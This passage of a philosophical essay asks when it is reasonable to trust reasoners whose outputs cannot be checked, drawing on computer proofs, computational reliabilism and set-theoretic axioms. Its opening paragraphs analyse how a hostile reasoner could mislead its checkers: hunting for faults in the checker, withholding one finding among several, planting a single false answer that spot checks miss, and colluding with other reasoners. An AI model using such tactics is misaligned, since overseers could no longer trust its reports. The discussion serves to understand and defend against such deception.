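A certificate or an interactive proof is equally safe whatever the reasoner's motive, because neither depends on trusting the reasoner. The same is true of a soundness proof derived from the reasoner's code, provided that this code is what actually runs. A hostile reasoner, however, has a reason to search for faults in the checker, so a kernel that has never failed with honest users may still fail with a hostile one.

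Certificates also leave the reasoner free to choose what to prove. Suppose a company asks a reasoner for weaknesses in its encryption, and the reasoner proves that nine exist but withholds a tenth. Everything the reasoner said is true, but the company may repair the nine and wrongly believe its messages are safe.

Random checks lose much of their value if the reasoner wants us to believe something. We can collect all the answers before choosing which to check, so that the reasoner can't adjust its answers to our choice. The usual statistics then apply to that batch. But the reasoner may need only one false answer, on the question that matters most, and if we check a random 300 answers out of 10,000, we have a 3% chance of including it. It makes more sense to check the answers with the most serious consequences, and to ask for certificates for those.

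Agreement between reasoners is also weaker evidence if they share an aim. Christiano suggests that civilisations trying to influence the same predictor might bargain to avoid wasting resources. Their programs could then agree on a false prediction even though the civilisations had developed in separate universes. Debate, by contrast, relies on each side gaining by exposing the other's false claims.

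New axioms and values come with no certificate, so a reasoner that wants to mislead its readers can do the most damage through them. A careful deceiver would choose a false axiom that is consistent with everything the programmers already accept, so they could not expose it by looking for contradictions. With the output of Christiano's simulated person, they may not have even that test. They could compare her goal with their own values, but they asked her because they didn't trust themselves to write those values down. If her answer surprised them, it might be because she understood more than they did or because she wanted something else.

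## When is it reasonable to trust what cannot be checked?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko imagined a brilliant mathematician, Simon, who announces theorems with proofs that nobody else can get through. His colleagues accept the theorems only because "Simon says", though they may well be right to believe him. Tymoczko thought that mathematicians who accept a computer proof are in a similar position.

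The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of more than 1,800 arrangements of regions. They used a computer to show that none of these arrangements can occur in it. Buechner (2017), in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, notes that one kind of arrangement took a million steps to check. The computer's output showed only whether each check had succeeded, and one critic called it "a sequence of yeses".

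Duede and Davey report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Tymoczko argued that belief in the four-color theorem rests on the premise that carefully written programs reliably output true claims. In his view, people can learn this only from experience, as they learn that a piece of laboratory equipment works. He concluded that it was the first theorem people knew *a posteriori* (with the help of experience) rather than *a priori* (by reasoning alone).

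*Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) describes several replies to Tymoczko. Paul Teller argued that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A good mathematician's argument may be a proof in the ordinary sense even if I can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that even a short hand calculation assumes that somebody carried it out correctly, so mathematics relied on experience long before it used computers.

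Appel and Haken's proof supports Detlefsen and Luker. It also required people to examine about ten thousand cases by hand, and Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, remarks that people worried about errors in the code but not about errors in her part. Appel, however, recalled one audience in which listeners over forty couldn't believe a proof by computer, while those under forty couldn't believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

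Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four-color theorem only a posteriori, but he added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. This seems right, so knowing a result only a posteriori doesn't settle how much to trust it. Trust also doesn't depend on understanding why a result is true. Programmers produced a formally checked version of the proof in 2005, and Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026) says that everyone is satisfied the theorem is true, although no proof lets a reader see why. The next day, Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reported a new proof that has given mathematicians important insights into graphs.

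### Relying on other minds

In 1998 the philosopher Tyler Burge rejected Tymoczko's assumption that people need evidence that a source is reliable before they can reasonably rely on it. Someone working through a long proof has to remember that she proved a lemma an hour ago. She doesn't test her memory first, and her proof contains no premise about its reliability. Burge held that she is *entitled* to rely on it unless she has a reason for doubt. In his terms, a person can have an entitlement without being able to explain it, whereas a justification is a reason that she has.

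Burge extended this to other people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he argued that speech is a sign of thought, that thought is a sign of a rational source, and that people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. He applied the same argument to the computer Appel and Haken used, because the computer carried out their method, only faster. They would have lost their entitlement to rely on the machine if they had learned that it was faulty, but they didn't first have to prove that it wasn't.

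He did not extend it to every source. He imagined a mathematical genius, much like Simon, whose explanations are too obscure for anyone to understand. A good record can justify believing the genius, but only in the way that past success justifies relying on a thermometer. Duede and Davey place trained neural networks in the same group. Suppose a network has never made a mistake in telling which graphs can be coloured with four colours, and it reports that all of Appel and Haken's cases pass. Nobody knows what procedure it followed, so its report is strong evidence but doesn't replace a proof. If the network also writes out a formal proof, a checker that people understand can remove the difficulty.

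Alexander's simulated civilisation falls somewhere between the genius and an ordinary colleague. Its programmers know the rules for the simulated particles, but these tell them little about how the inhabitants reason. The programmers might seem entitled to take the inhabitants' word, since they are human-like beings who make assertions, but the third step is weak here because a rational source may have a reason to mislead people or may just be playing with the keyboard. The programmers know this before they read any entries, so they already have a reason for doubt and need evidence to answer it.

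By 2013 Burge thought he had made a large mistake in claiming that another person's word can give purely a priori support, because the listener must first perceive the words. The same presumably applies to reading a printout. He still held that people may accept what others tell them without first inferring that the speaker is reliable.

Buechner objects that Burge makes it too easy to have a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. If the four-colour theorem is true but Appel and Haken's program had a bug, then on Burge's account their belief would be justified, but they would be right only by luck. This is a problem for a definition of knowledge, but it hardly shows that their belief was unreasonable, since any fallible source can be right by luck.

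### Opacity and reliability

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given her nature, she could never know them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) interpret these elements as steps in a justification, which she would have to be able to see and check. A program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to someone who understands the hardware, but a climate simulation is opaque to everyone because no human could go through all its steps. The same is true of the program that produces L, the list of the inhabitants' axioms, even though its programmers could look up any line of the code.

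Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in believing the results of such a process if it is reliable, meaning it produces true results most of the time. They call this view *computational reliabilism*. It adapts Alvin Goldman's more general theory of justified belief, which doesn't require the believer to know that the process is reliable. To account for how scientists test their methods, Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who considers a method reliable should be able to give reasons. They list four sources of such reasons, and the table applies each one to the simulated civilisation.

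| Source of reliability | Use in an ordinary simulation | Use for the axioms in L |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Confirms that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit measurements | Can confirm that the program follows its physical laws, but nobody can measure whether a new axiom is true |
| Robustness analysis | Tests whether very different models give the same result | Could compare civilisations with different bodies and histories |
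| History of successes and failures | Shows how similar simulations have performed | No earlier civilisation has a checked record of new axioms |
| Expert knowledge | Lets specialists judge whether a result is plausible | Set theorists can judge familiar axioms better than unfamiliar ones |

Validation is the most serious gap. A simulation that follows the laws of physics exactly will tend to get the weather right, because the weather follows those laws too. But an equally exact simulation of mathematicians will reproduce their mistakes along with their discoveries, so even if the programmers proved that their code had no bugs, they would still have no evidence about the fifth axiom.

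Robustness analysis looks more promising. Durán and Formanek describe two epidemic simulations, one representing individual Italians and the other representing whole populations in grid cells. If such different models agree, the result probably doesn't come from a quirk of either. Likewise, if a thousand unlike civilisations all typed the same axiom, this would be some evidence for it. But they could all make the same mistake if they shared a tendency to extend patterns from finite collections to infinite ones, as Frege did when he let every property define a set.

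Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain of reasons ends. A simulation that uses random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them, and the test of that program has to be reliable too. Alexander's chains of endorsement have the same difficulty.

Durán (2025) revises the theory in *Beyond transparency*. He defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a good record. He also regroups the indicators into three types, which cover an algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the ways a community comes to accept it. Trust in a microscope, for example, rests on the laws of optics, the skill of its users, and other scientists' ability to accept or reject what those users report seeing.

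Durán's main example shows why he wants more than a good track record. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Durán reports that it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that, however accurate the network is, its output does not justify believing that someone is a criminal, because facial features alone are no grounds for that belief.

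Durán's conclusion is surely right, but it fits awkwardly with his definition, under which an algorithm that is right most of the time is reliable and its outputs are justified. The best way to reconcile them is to appeal to the "appropriate range of cases". Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces, and without a theory that connects faces to crime, we have no reason to expect it to. The inhabitants' axioms raise the same problem. A civilisation might agree with us about every axiom we know, but we would still need a reason to expect it to be right about the next one. If that reason had to come from established mathematics, we could never justify trusting any reasoner about anything beyond it.

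*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a weaker version of the theory, in which reliability gives a person defeasible reasons to use an output in action and further deliberation. It also proposes complementarity as a new indicator of reliability. Complementarity usually means that a team of people and AI does better than either does alone. This indicator can help a doctor who later learns which diagnoses were right, but the programmers couldn't measure it for new axioms because they have no answers to compare them with.

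### Rewarded for the truth

Another possible reason to trust L is its origin. The programmers set up the civilisation to reward true axioms and punish false ones, which may make the axioms its inhabitants eventually type likely to be true. People give similar arguments for trusting their own senses, which evolved in animals that tended to die if they misjudged a distance.

Whether such trust is reasonable depends on whether the rewards track the truth. Alexander's decoy monoliths punish only falsehoods chosen in advance, but a decoy could do slightly better by searching for proofs in ZFC and punishing any entry that ZFC refutes. If ZFC is sound, the decoy would cover infinitely many falsehoods that nobody had thought of, but it would never punish a false axiom that ZFC can't refute.

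Suppose X is such an axiom. One group of inhabitants accepts X and another rejects it, but they agree about everything ZFC can settle. Both groups receive the same punishments, so the decoys don't favour the group that is right. Rewarding strong axioms doesn't help either, since X and its negation may be equally strong. The argument from origin therefore needs a further premise, that habits which prevent errors we can recognise also prevent errors we can't. This is plausible for habits like rereading a proof, but much less so for a hunch about infinite sets.

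Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field raised a more general difficulty. In 1973 Benacerraf pointed out that knowledge usually involves some causal contact with the thing known. I know there is a tree outside because light from it reaches my eyes. But numbers and sets, if they exist outside space and time, don't cause anything. Field later restated the challenge without relying on any theory of knowledge. Mathematicians' beliefs about sets are supposed to be mostly true, and if nothing explains why those beliefs match the facts, the match looks like an enormous coincidence.

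We can partly explain why some mathematical beliefs are reliable. An animal that sees three lions enter a cave and two come out is more likely to survive if it can subtract. Logic explains why theorems are true if the axioms are. But it is hard to see how facts about very large infinite sets could have affected anyone's survival. The simulated inhabitants are in the same position, except that their programmers can reward them for believing some truths about infinite sets. This connects their beliefs to the facts, but only for truths that the programmers already know or can derive.

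Field himself denied that mathematics is literally true, though he accepted that it is useful. Others, including the philosopher Mark Balaguer, have suggested that every consistent theory of sets correctly describes some part of mathematical reality. The match would then be easy to explain, because any consistent axioms would be true of something. The programmers would only need to believe that L is consistent. But they would have to give up the idea that L could reveal the one right answer to questions such as whether the continuum hypothesis is true, since some consistent theories imply it and others imply its negation.

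The challenge applies to humans as much as to the inhabitants, so it gives us no reason to trust our own axioms more than theirs. It also undermines the claim that the origin of either set of axioms makes that set probably true.

Alexander accepts that people occasionally propose false axioms, but he thinks this does no lasting harm because others correct them over time. Such correction might be another reason to trust mathematics that originated with humans, but the monolith's instructions don't allow it. Even if the inhabitants have an excellent tradition of criticism, each entry shows only what they believed on the day they typed it.

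### Judging an axiom by its consequences

If the source of X can't settle whether X is true, the programmers can examine X itself. Kurt Gödel described two ways to do this in a 1947 essay on the continuum problem. An axiom may follow from a better understanding of what a set is. Mathematicians may also accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory, if it makes many known theorems easier to prove, clarifies a whole field and provides powerful methods for solving problems.

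In "Believing the Axioms" (1988), the philosopher Penelope Maddy showed that set theorists rely heavily on the consequences of new axioms to defend them. She later argued that this practice needs no further philosophical backing, because if an axiom serves the aims of mathematics well, that is a good mathematical reason to adopt it.

A well-known example comes from games in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance determines which infinite sequences are wins for the first player. Such a game is *determined* if one of the players has a strategy that always wins. In 1970 Donald Martin proved that every game in a certain large family is determined. The family includes all games with Borel rules, which are built up step by step from very simple ones. For the proof, he assumed that there is a measurable cardinal, an infinite number far larger than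 any that ZFC can prove to exist. In 1975 he proved the result for the Borel games from ZFC alone.

Martin's second theorem confirmed a consequence of the axiom that measurable cardinals exist, but this is evidence that the axiom is consistent with ZFC rather than direct evidence that it is true. If ZFC had refuted the result about Borel games, it would also have refuted the axiom, which implies that result. So as long as an axiom is consistent with ZFC, ZFC will prove every consequence of it that ZFC can settle, even if the axiom is false.

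Making proofs shorter isn't a sign of truth either, because the speed-up argument described earlier works just as well for false axioms.

Only consequences that ZFC can't settle could distinguish a true axiom from a merely consistent one, and people have to judge those consequences by their plausibility. Gödel studied the axiom V = L, which states that every set appears in a certain step-by-step construction. This axiom is extremely fruitful and settles many questions, including the continuum hypothesis. But in 1961, Dana Scott proved that it contradicts another fruitful axiom, which states that measurable cardinals exist. If there is a fact of the matter, at least one of the two axioms must be false.

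The two axioms also have conflicting consequences for more familiar objects. If a measurable cardinal exists, every set in a certain family of definable sets of real numbers has a well-defined length, in a generalised sense, but if V = L, some set in that family doesn't. Most set theorists prefer the first result, which is tidier, and Maddy adds that V = L restricts which sets there are, while the aim of set theory is to include as many structures as possible. These are good reasons to work with measurable cardinals, but they don't show that any exist, because reality might be untidy and a restrictive axiom might be true. Durán notes the same problem in physics, where Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their positions well but was wrong about how they move.

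The programmers could use this method on any entry in L. The inhabitants might help, because their thousands of years of theorems would show what follows from X, and the programmers could check each derivation. For results like Goldbach's conjecture, as we saw, X would only need to be consistent with ordinary arithmetic, not true. But an inhabitant who wanted to mislead the programmers might have chosen X because its consequences are attractive.

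### The human case

Nobody has a list of a human mathematician's axioms either. She can name the axioms of ZFC, but she accepted arithmetic long before she heard of them, and she may revise them if they lead to absurd conclusions. A neuroscientist with a complete model of her brain would have the same kind of access to her as the programmers have to their civilisation, and would find it just as hard to work out what she assumes.

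The model might not even show when she makes a mistake. Buechner draws on an argument by Saul Kripke about machines that can break down. If a device outputs 8 when given 2, it may be a faulty squaring device or a cubing device that works properly. Its physical behaviour alone doesn't settle which, so we need some idea of what it is meant to compute. Buechner points out that brains can malfunction too. A neuroscientist who wanted to prove that a mathematician reasons soundly would therefore need a standard of correct mathematics from outside the brain.

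People trust mathematicians without having a list of their axioms, and they are right to. Anyone who required such a list would also have to stop trusting their own arithmetic, so the lack of one isn't enough reason to distrust a reasoner.

A reasoner without such a list may not deserve the trust we give ourselves. We have to rely on our own reasoning, because we would need it even to test whether it works, and we can't prove it sound from within, but we don't have to rely on L. We also know a good deal about how human mathematicians work. They publish their arguments, other people look for errors, and some of their mathematics has survived a century of use. If the simulated inhabitants work the same way, we have similar reasons to trust them, but those reasons weaken as the programmers give them larger brains and stronger motives.

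People's trust in mathematicians is also narrower than the trust the programmers would need. When a respected mathematician announces that she has proved a theorem, her colleagues often believe her before reading the proof, but they don't accept a new axiom for set theory on her word. They ask what it implies, whether it conflicts with other axioms they find attractive, and why she thinks it is true. A simulated civilisation that only types axioms into a monolith can't explain why it thinks they are true.
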